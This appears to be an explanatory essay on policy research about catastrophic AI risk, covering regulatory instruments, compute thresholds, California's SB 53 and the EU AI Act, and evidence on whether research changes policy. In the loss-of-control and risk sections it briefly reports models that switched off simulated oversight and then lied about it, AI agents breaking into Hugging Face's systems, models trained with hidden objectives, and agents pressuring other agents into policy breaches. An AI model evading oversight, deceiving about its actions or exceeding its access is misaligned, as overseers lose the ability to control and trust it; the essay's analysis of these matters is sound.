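# Policy research on catastrophic AI risk: what it can achieve, where it falls short, and how early or badly aimed rules can backfire

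## What is catastrophic AI risk, and what can governments do about it?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence contributes to harm on the scale of mass death, societal collapse or permanent loss of human control. This includes both a terrorist using a chatbot to solve a laboratory problem and an AI system acting against the wishes of everyone who built it. Fraud, biased hiring software and lost jobs can do serious harm, but they fall outside the definition.

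Most of the discussion concerns general-purpose AI, meaning systems that learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and operating a computer. Researchers call the most capable of these at any given time frontier models, and the companies that build them frontier developers. There are few such companies, partly because of the cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it is probably the closest thing governments have to a shared account of the evidence. It draws on work published before December 2025, so some of its judgements are already out of date.

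### The main forms of the risk

Cyberattacks are the best-documented form of AI misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and that in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. None of this amounts to a catastrophe. Most of the evidence comes from incident reports and threat intelligence, which rarely show whether AI or something else caused a change in attacks. Defenders use much the same tools to find and repair flaws, so it remains unclear which side gains more.

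Researchers have documented that AI models have skills relevant to making biological weapons, but they have not documented harm from this use. In one study, a 2025 OpenAI model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a weapon. A novice would still need equipment, regulated materials and the practical skill to carry out complicated procedures, and some experts think these barriers remain high.

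Uplift studies directly measure how much an AI model helps people with a task by comparing a group that uses the model with a group that has only the internet. Early studies found small effects or none. A later one, which used models without the relevant safeguards, found that they helped substantially on stand-in tasks. Bengio and colleagues caution that the earlier studies had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and went out of date quickly. A realistic experiment might also breach national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, so researchers often test harmless procedures, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, and then guess how far the results apply to dangerous ones.

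Experts disagree most about loss of control. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the problem in time. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that would all have to hold: the system must be capable of undermining human control, it must tend to use that capability, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems could not meet the first condition, though laboratory tests had shown early signs. In those tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then produced false statements about what they had done.

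In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined the case and reported in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that all three conditions had been present at once in a real system. The change in tone since the February report comes partly from different definitions, and not from different leadership, since Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The February report reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, while the panel uses the term for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People did halt the Hugging Face incident, so it does not meet the stricter definition.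 It is still much stronger evidence than a laboratory demonstration, because the target was another company's working systems.

The last form of risk, seizure of power and war, has the least evidence behind it. Someone with access to a model's development could seek power by training it to serve a hidden objective, which the model would then pursue in every office and agency that uses it. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives. Bengio and colleagues treat it as not established that anyone could do this in practice to a highly capable model without being discovered, and they note that some researchers expect ordinary security measures to be enough to prevent it. The usual worries about war are that AI could speed up military decisions until nobody has time to check them, or could give one state a lead so large that its rivals feel pressed to strike first. The two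 scientific bodies offer little help on war, since the UN panel's mandate is limited to the non-military domain and the February report has no chapter on the subject.

### What governments can do

Proposals for regulating AI developers draw on a fairly small set of instruments. They run roughly from lightest to heaviest:

1. Voluntary standards are practices that companies adopt without legal compulsion. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated a safety framework, a statement of which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.
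2. Transparency rules make developers disclose plans, test results or incidents, without telling them how to build their models.
3. Incident reporting obliges a developer to notify an authority when something goes wrong, a practice long familiar in aviation and medicine. After the Hugging Face break-in Brando Benifei, who had steered the EU's AI law through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.
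4. Outside testing gives people who do not work for the developer access to a model so that they can look for dangerous capabilities, ideally before release.
5. Liability makes a company pay for harm that its models cause. It requires no approval in advance, but a court has to trace the harm to somebody, which is difficult when several AI agents from different firms have acted on one another.
6. Licensing forbids a company to build or release certain models without official permission.
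7. Export controls restrict the sale of key goods, above all advanced AI chips, to particular countries. The United States has applied them to China, with several revisions, since 2022.
8. A pause or ban stops the development of some class of AI, for a time or for good.

The ranking is only approximate, since a liability rule with ruinous damages may burden a company more than a lenient licence. Governments can also get the effect of an instrument without enacting it. In 2026, the US government decided for a while who could use some AI models, although no licensing law existed. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government early access to new models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) pointed out that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners",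 at the government's request, and released it to the public on 9 July. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #77* that the government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities.

Governments can reduce the risk without regulating AI developers. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes a biological attack harder whether or not an AI model helped plan it. Broad-spectrum antivirals, better disease surveillance and sturdier power grids also offer protection regardless of AI's role. Bengio and colleagues classify such measures as societal resilience and argue for them because other safeguards will sometimes fail.

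### Training compute

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and most legislators have chosen a definition based on training compute. In a legal threshold, "compute" means the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Elsewhere, the word can also refer to the chips themselves or to their speed, measured in operations per second.

For most language models, engineers estimate that total as about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The 6 arises because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token, and four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust that parameter. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data therefore needs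 about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold of 10^25 in the EU's AI Act and below the threshold of 10^26 in California's law.

Legislators like to use training compute as the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins and so know in advance whether the law will apply. Tests of a finished model come too late for that. The number is also hard to dispute and fairly hard to hide. To reach 10^26 operations with chips that each manage 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer would have to run 25,000 of them for nearly four months, which would show up in chip orders and electricity bills. Above all, models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and the expense keeps start-ups and university laboratories out of the law's reach. However, compute is only an indirect measure of danger, and it can become less accurate as developers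 find other ways to improve their models.

### Research, advocacy and policy

Policy researchers try to find out what would work, advocates push for a particular measure, and policy is what a government or company adopts. For example, a researcher studying incident reporting might compare the systems used in aviation and medicine, and ask whether companies report more when the law shields them from punishment. An advocate persuaded by the answer might then campaign for a bill that requires reporting. If the bill passes, the duty to report becomes policy, even if the research behind it was weak.

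In practice, studying AI policy and trying to shape it overlap. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* adopts a definition of the field as "the study and shaping" of the institutions that affect AI. Its division of the work into three kinds is more useful here. Problem-clarifying work examines what the danger is and how soon it may arrive. Dafoe's *AI Governance*, an early agenda for the field, likewise lists questions that could prove pivotal. Option-identifying work identifies who could act and what tools they could use. Prescriptive work recommends measures, from better use of existing law to licensing regimes and permanent pauses. The review found the literature on the problem better organised than the literature on concrete proposals, which matters to legislators who have to draft laws.

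The major scientific assessments deliberately avoid prescribing policy. Bengio and colleagues make no specific recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Advocacy groups do recommend policies, and rightly so. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the US House of Representatives circulated a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years, meaning that federal law would displace them. A safety group promptly objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The objection may be right, but it is a judgement about what Congress should do, and a reader should weigh it differently from a measurement.

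### Where regulation stands in December 2026

US federal policy on frontier models relies on the voluntary arrangements in the June order. In August the White House finalised a framework for testing models, but it had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). California and New York have binding laws, which a federal statute could still displace. The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission's AI Office has been able to fine them and order models off the market, as 高 reports. But the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated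 October 2026). The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models, but its AI Security Institute tests them by agreement with the developers. Since 2023 China has required security assessments for public-facing generative AI services that could influence public opinion, and controlling content is one of its main concerns.

These governments are all acting, or declining to act, with patchy knowledge of what matters most. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", since early rules may prove useless or harmful and late ones may arrive after the damage. It is easy to underrate the harm that early rules can do. For example, a broad restriction on AI that finds software flaws would also take the tool away from the people who repair them, and could leave a country easier to attack. Good research might warn the drafters of this, if it exists in time and they read it. The open questions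 are how far research can improve the rules, and how much damage governments can do by writing them before they know enough.

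## How could policy research reduce the risk?

A policy study can reduce AI risk only if people act on it. Its finding has to be correct, and someone has to turn that finding into a usable proposal. A government or company then has to adopt the proposal, the drafters have to keep its substance, and an authority has to enforce the result. Finally, developers have to change what they do. A failure at any step can waste the work done at the others.

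Policy research has helped reduce risk before, in nuclear security. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, two American foundations funded a study of what might happen to its more than 27,000 nuclear weapons. Ash Carter, who co-wrote the study, briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, then stayed after the meeting to draft a bill with Senate staff. The resulting programme received hundreds of millions of dollars and had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, begins *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* with this example and goes on to explain what it hopes to achieve with its AI grants. The senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme, so the study may have sped up the law more than caused it.

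### From a study to a change in behaviour

Findings about catastrophic risk are usually estimates that rest on several assumptions. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the London institute GovAI, studied what tests of AI models imply about bioterrorism. In one scenario, AI raises the share of science and engineering graduates able to make a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion in damage. The estimate does not address how likely AI is to give attackers that much help. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, arrived at similar middle estimates,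 but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

Policy research can turn estimates of risk into specific measures that legislators can enact. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) listed options such as licensing large clusters of chips and requiring incident reports, but conceded that nobody had yet worked any of them out in enough detail to implement. GovAI's researchers have since done some of this detailed work, such as designing ways for an outside reviewer to check whether a company is following its own safety framework.

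Adoption depends heavily on timing. After vetoing an earlier AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor asked a group of experts to help develop workable rules. The group published its final report on 17 June 2025, recommending an approach it called "trust, but verify", without endorsing any bill. Three weeks later, State Senator Scott Wiener added several of its recommendations to SB 53, a bill already before the legislature (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The amended bill required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents.

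Bills can still lose important provisions during drafting. The July version of SB 53 protected employees and contractors who exposed critical risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. Researchers sometimes join the drafting, partly to prevent such losses. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, for example, helped draft the EU's code of practice as a vice-chair. The code explains how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the AI Act.

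Whoever enforces a law then has to settle what the statute left open. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, examines these choices for SB 53, including which companies the law should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. Officials may also have nothing to enforce if an incident falls outside a law's scope. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents. Where the law does apply, officials may need outside help to check what companies tell them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how third parties could rigorously assess safety and security practices at the leading developers.

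The last step is for companies to change what they do. In September 2026 LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, published an explainer for developers' technical staff on SB 53's reporting rules for models used internally. Other researchers check whether companies' behaviour has changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study of whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House and another that evaluates their safety frameworks.

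### Written answers or trained people

In most of these examples, research is a source of documents. Dafoe called this the product model in a 2020 essay and argued that it misses most of the value of research. He assumes that someone, perhaps a chief executive or a head of state, will eventually make an important decision, and that research should help that person decide well. In the product model, it does so by providing written answers to specific questions. The model fits vaccine research well, since everyone knows in advance what the product is for.

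In the field-building model, research mainly produces people who understand the problem, know one another and have enough standing for officials to listen to them. These people can adapt their ideas to decisions nobody has foreseen. Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research came from assets like these and the rest from the written results.

The argument for this is that detailed plans go out of date. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need to control them. But the negotiations of 1945 and 1946 depended on things Wells could not have known about, such as bargaining over Eastern Europe, espionage and the quirks of a few officials. The most serious plan for international control needed people like Robert Oppenheimer, who understood the physics and could work on the plan as events unfolded.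 The effort still failed, so involving experts does not guarantee success.

The 80% figure is one person's estimate, and it would be hard to disprove because the benefit would come from a future decision that nobody can yet identify. Institutes can track careers instead. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its fellowships in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows. About 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Fellows are selected so strictly that many might have found such jobs anyway, and the 60% figure does not measure whether their work reduces risk.

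Muehlhauser offers some support in *lukeprog's quick takes*, crediting most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. The examples include export controls on chips and the draft of the EU's code of practice. Muehlhauser's team recommends grants in this field, so the view is informed but hardly neutral. The next section discusses whether researchers brought about such measures.

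Dafoe also expected the product model to fit better as particular problems became urgent and needed a written solution. That has now happened in California and Brussels, where officials have laws to apply and need usable answers. But the two models overlap. One author of *Trust but Verify* has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, bringing knowledge that never went into the report. Another has joined Anthropic, so the people a field trains do not all end up working for regulators.

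### Tools for testing and checking

Sometimes policymakers lack a technical tool, and better arguments or better-connected advisers can't make up for it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Ordinary safety research, by contrast, tries to make AI systems themselves safer. Technical governance research can show where a rule is needed, help officials compare the options, and make a rule enforceable, for instance by giving an auditor a reliable way to test a model without seeing its inner workings.

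Laws have sometimes relied on tools that nobody had built. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model passes the Act's compute threshold. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that no method then existed to verify whether someone was training a large model. A developer could easily comply, but a regulator would have had trouble catching one that chose not to. The paper also found that laws called for safety evaluations that nobody had yet devised for many kinds of risk.

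Verification might catch a developer that hides a large training run on chips rented from a cloud company. The cloud company already collects general data on how customers use its chips, and software might be able to recognise training from patterns in that data. Electricity use is another clue, but climate simulations and financial modelling can have similar power use, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A determined customer could also disguise the run by splitting it across several accounts and providers, or by adding pointless calculations.

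*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes AI verification as a recently emerged research agenda. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) studies one approach, which is to identify what chips are doing from the physical signals they give off. Verification alone can't enforce an international agreement. The agreement would also need clear rules and an institution able to penalise violations, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes before turning to chip tracking and inspections.

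New uses of AI keep creating more gaps. Governance researcher Patricia Paskov argues that every existing framework assesses single models, although AI agents increasingly interact with one another. In Paskov's preliminary tests, agents approved 5% of requests that broke a policy. Approvals rose to 11% when the researchers prompted the requesting agent to use coercion, and to 14% when they prompted it to use persuasion, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, an event summary from the research group FAR.AI. A company's model could pass every test on its own and still be part of a system that fails in this way.

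Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tools they discuss are speculative and that some could do harm. For example, chips that report on their own use would help an inspector find a secret training run, but they could also help a government spy on people using the same hardware for legitimate work.

### Agendas for different futures

Which of these tools deserves work first depends on what a researcher expects to happen. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, make this unusually explicit. They wrote the agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley that regards human extinction as a likely result of present AI development. It sorts about 400 research questions mainly by four scenarios:

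| Scenario | What happens | A question that matters there |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development together, and eventually use them | How can governments make sure that nobody uses known chips to break the halt? |
| US National Project | The US government races to build advanced AI and to control its development worldwide | How would the project recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous? |
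| Light-Touch | Companies go on developing AI with little government intervention | How much should governments be able to see of private development? |
| Threat of Sabotage | Rival states hold AI back by threatening to sabotage one another's projects | Can states see one another's progress well enough for the threat to work? |

Some questions arise in every scenario, such as how much compute the most capable models will need. For others, the right answer depends on the scenario. Under Light-Touch, better security at AI companies is clearly desirable because it stops foreign states from stealing models. Under Threat of Sabotage, security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor the companies and, if necessary, interfere. Research that made the companies impenetrable could then upset the balance between those states.

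Barnett and Scher favour a halt, and most of their agenda concerns how to make one possible. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt and high under both a national project and Light-Touch. These ratings are their own judgements, based largely on the premise that nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe and that finding out may take decades. A reader who expects ordinary safety engineering to keep up would rate Light-Touch much more favourably and give less priority to designing a halt.

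### When nobody knows whether a rule would help

Open Philanthropy uses the term "sign uncertainty" for not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might make AI safer, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. The possibility of harm lowers the average value of a grant. A grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20.

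Informed people change their minds about whether a policy would do more good than harm. In 2022, Muehlhauser weakly favoured subsidies for American chip-making and AI research, but a year later weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. Muehlhauser added that further analysis could reverse this judgement again.

An invented example shows how sign uncertainty affects the whole path from study to law. Suppose that a finding has a 0.5 chance of being right. A government adopts the resulting proposal with a chance of 0.1, the drafters keep it intact with a chance of 0.5, and an authority enforces it with a chance of 0.6, each step assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. If everything works, the rule removes 5% of whatever risk there was. The expected cut is

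0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 5% = 0.075%.

This treats a wrong finding as harmless, but governments can adopt and enforce bad proposals too. Suppose that a rule built on a wrong finding has the same chance of getting through and raises the risk by 3%. The expected increase is

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 3% = 0.045%.

The net cut is therefore only 0.03%, less than half the first figure.

Adoption, drafting and enforcement multiply the benefit and the harm equally, so they don't change whether a proposal helps on average. In this example, it does so only if the finding has more than a 37.5% chance of being right, the value of p at which 5 × p equals 3 × (1 − p). Below that, a more persuasive advocate makes the expected outcome worse.

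Above that level, checking can still do more good than campaigning. Doubling the chance of adoption would double the net cut to 0.06%. If researchers instead tested the proposal, and the test raised their justified confidence from 0.5 to 0.7, the net cut would be 0.078%. The test might also show that the proposal is a mistake, and they could then drop it. But checking takes time, and legislators may turn to other issues. In this example, even a favourable result would not justify the delay if the chance of adoption fell from 10% to below about 4%.

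Even a net cut of 0.03% can be worth a lot when the stakes are large. If AI added $100 billion of damage a year, as in Righetti's scenario, a 0.03% cut would save $30 million a year, compared with the $11.9 million GovAI spent on all its work in 2025. Reducing a 1% chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by the same proportion would save 3,000 lives on average.

The check still matters when the stakes are high, because high stakes magnify mistakes as much as benefits. If the wrong rule raised the risk by 6% instead of 3%, the net result in the example would be an increase of 0.015%, or 1,500 expected deaths in the same disaster. Researchers can rarely estimate a rule's effect precisely enough to tell those two cases apart.

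## Has research of this kind changed what governments do?

Policymakers act on research when someone shows it to them, though less often than researchers expect, and the strength of the evidence influences them less than it should. The strongest support for this comes from experiments in local government unrelated to AI. For AI policy there are only case histories, which make it much harder to establish cause and effect.

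### Experiments with mayors and city departments

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention. They invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on what randomised trials had found about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Surveyors phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they sent reminders. About 32% of the towns in the control group did, and attending the session made a town more likely to send them, by about 10 percentage points.

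Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, so an invitation by itself raised adoption by roughly 4 points. The estimate for those who attended is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 21 points. The experiment also cannot show that mayors acted because of the evidence, since a recommendation to send letters without it might have worked as well.

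In a companion experiment, 764 municipal officials could give up lottery tickets to learn what a study of early childhood programmes had found. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and about three quarters changed their estimates after seeing the result. They trusted large studies more than small ones. One American study had 38 times as many participants as another, but the officials gave it only about five times as much weight against their prior opinions, when under simple statistical assumptions they should have given it 38 times as much.

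DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, studied governments that had tested a policy themselves. From 2015 to 2019, departments in 30 US cities ran 73 randomised trials with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate, such as rewording a letter. The cities later adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Collins (2024), in a commentary on the study titled *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted 25% of the changes whose measured effect was negative.

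The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent, rather than introduced a new one. Cost does not seem to explain this, because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They attribute it mainly to inertia. Once a city improves an existing letter, the new wording goes out again the next year without a further decision, but a new letter goes out again only if someone decides to send it. Both the experts and the practitioners they surveyed had overestimated how much evidence would affect adoption.

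The Brazilian result probably overstates how much research can influence AI policy. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, several trials had shown that they work, and a mayor can order them directly. A law on frontier models must pass a legislature, faces well-funded opponents and has no trials to support it. On the other hand, a researcher who spends months with a senator's staff can convey much more than a 45-minute talk can. The finding about inertia seems more likely to apply to AI policy, and it suggests that a measure is more likely to be adopted if companies or agencies already do something like it.

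### How safety frameworks became law

No AI company had published a safety framework before September 2023, but two years later California had made one compulsory for the largest developers. In May 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues, some of whom worked at the leading AI companies, published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*. They proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and base decisions about training and release on the results. On 26 September the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, published a proposal for "responsible scaling policies". AISafety.info's *What are responsible scaling policies (RSPs)* explains that METR meant a document in which a developer specifies what level of model capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue.

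Anthropic had published the first such policy a week earlier and thanked the evaluators for their help with it, so the dates alone don't show that the company had the idea first.

The British government then asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. METR kept working with companies directly. In *Published company policies*, its index of these documents, it links to example frameworks it has drafted and offers to help developers with their own.

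In July 2025 the EU's code of practice made writing a safety framework part of the standard way to comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 introduced a similar requirement in September, and New York's RAISE Act also contains one.

This is the best evidence that AI policy research has influenced governments, because the idea was distinctive, its origin can be dated, and it can be traced from one document to the next. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, which is close to what the evaluators proposed. But METR's definition and the Seoul promise also included a point at which a developer would stop. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it weighs risks before deploying a model, and then to follow its own document, but not to name any condition under which it would stop.

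Companies also had their own reasons to like the idea. AISafety.info lists the main objections, which are that such policies relieve the pressure for regulation, shift the burden of proof onto people worried about safety, and amount to a promissory note. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic disagrees and calls the policies "pauses done right". If the objectors are right, the research did change policy, but by giving the industry a milder alternative to licensing, though nobody can know whether a stricter law would otherwise have passed.

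Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and its competitors already followed, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Similarly, the changes that lasted in the American cities were mostly edits to letters already in use.

### The California Report

SB 53 also drew on a more official piece of research, a report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. The vetoed bill would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk, and Newsom wrote in his veto message that any California approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the group that wrote the report. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's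 *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025). The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses before finishing the report.

The worst harms from AI have not happened, so nobody can measure them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) therefore studied the history of other technologies, focusing on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, yet from 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed doubt. The first compulsory warning, in 1966, was a single line on the packet. ExxonMobil's scientists modelled global warming quite accurately while the company called such projections speculative. The internet's early designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and the security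 weaknesses remained after the internet grew beyond that community. The report also includes three short success stories about seat belts, building codes and pesticides.

From these cases Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should make companies disclose what they know about risks and let outsiders check it. California's legislators followed some of this advice more closely than the rest:

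| Advice in the California Report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Developers should publish their safety practices and test results | Requires this of developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Developers should have to report serious incidents, and the public should be able to | Does both |
| Whistleblower protection could cover dangers that break no law | Covers them, but protects only employees who work on safety risks |
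| Independent outsiders should assess the risks | Requires companies to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but not to use any |
| Researchers who test models in the public interest need legal protection | Contains no such protection |
| Thresholds should not rest on compute alone, and generic measures of company size are a poor choice | Combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold |

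On the whole, the legislators kept requirements that the leading companies already met and dropped those that would have made them do something new. An Assembly committee added compulsory third-party audits in July 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported, but legislators had removed them by September. The bill's revenue threshold conflicts with the report's explicit warning that small firms can build risky models. Three business groups quoted that warning to oppose the bill, while Anthropic cited the report to support it.

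People often credit the report with the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) describes SB 53 as building on the report's recommendations. The group's three leaders were more guarded, saying that the law "moves us towards" their principles. Wiener amended the bill in July to "more closely align" it with the report, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*.

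But Wiener had wanted much of this before the group existed. MultiState was surprised by how closely the group's principles matched the vetoed bill, which already provided for safety protocols, whistleblower protection and a public computing cluster. A simpler explanation for why the governor signed the second bill and not the first is that companies objected to it less. KQED made this point bluntly in its headline, *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Adam Billen, who testified for the bill, praised the working group, but in a hearing transcript published by CalMatters he attributed the last round of amendments to negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The report probably affected the governor's willingness to sign a bill more than it affected Wiener's goals.

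The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argued that the draft's claim of a missed opportunity to secure the internet relied on hindsight, since regulators in the mid-1970s could not have known what the network would become. The critics have the stronger case on this point. Even in the final version, Bommasani and colleagues write that researchers had identified the weaknesses "decades" before a worm infected 5–10% of connected machines in 1988, but the earliest article they cite dates from 1976, only 12 years before the worm. The critics also saw no evidence that frontier models had made much difference to cyberattacks or any other danger, though the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 has since weakened that judgement. They welcomed the report's call to protect independent researchers and its advice to ask how much danger AI adds beyond that posed by existing tools such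 as search engines.

The choice of cases has a deeper problem. In the long case studies, the danger was real and governments responded too weakly or too late, and in the short ones, regulation worked. None concerns a danger that failed to appear or a rule that made things worse, so the cases can show how delay does damage but not how often delay is the mistake. Some people who commented on the draft made a version of this complaint, and others objected that AI companies disclose far more than tobacco companies ever did.

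### Did theorists bring about arms control?

Researchers who hope to influence AI policy often look back to the arms control theorists of the 1950s and 1960s. Earlier campaigners had mostly wanted disarmament because they thought fewer weapons meant less danger. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that rivals share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, and that the most dangerous weapons are those that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Missile defences can make a first strike more tempting, because they might stop the weakened retaliation that follows. They also give the other side a reason to build more missiles. On this reasoning, two enemies could both become safer by agreeing not to build missile defences.

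The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to defending two sites each against ballistic missiles. In a 1992 study, *The Emergence of Cooperation*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced the treaty to an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how something works and what to do about it. In Adler's account, American strategists and scientists worked out the ideas, carried them into government and passed them to Soviet colleagues at meetings such as the Pugwash conferences. He also thought politicians played a large part by selecting the ideas that suited them.

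The strongest evidence for Adler's argument is that the Soviet leadership changed its mind. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits on missile defence in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be the problem. Five years later, the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Halperin had worked on the issue at the Pentagon in the late 1960s.

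Yet both governments had reasons to sign that were unrelated to theory. Missile defences were expensive and worked poorly. In 1969 an attempt to block the American system failed in the Senate only on a tied vote, and the Soviet Union had cause to fear that the Americans would build a better one. The agreement on offensive weapons signed on the same day fits Adler's argument less well. It left both sides free to put several warheads on one missile, although such missiles increase the reward for striking first, which the theorists had warned against. The United States was ahead in this technology and did not want to give it up. The theory may well explain why the two governments chose to limit defences, but it does much less to explain why they wanted an agreement.

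California's legislators treated the advice on audits in much the same way. The most informative cases are those where research conflicts with powerful interests, and in both histories the interests mostly won. Research can still be useful, because a government that is ready to act has to choose among designs. But these cases are a reason to doubt a researcher who takes credit for a whole law.

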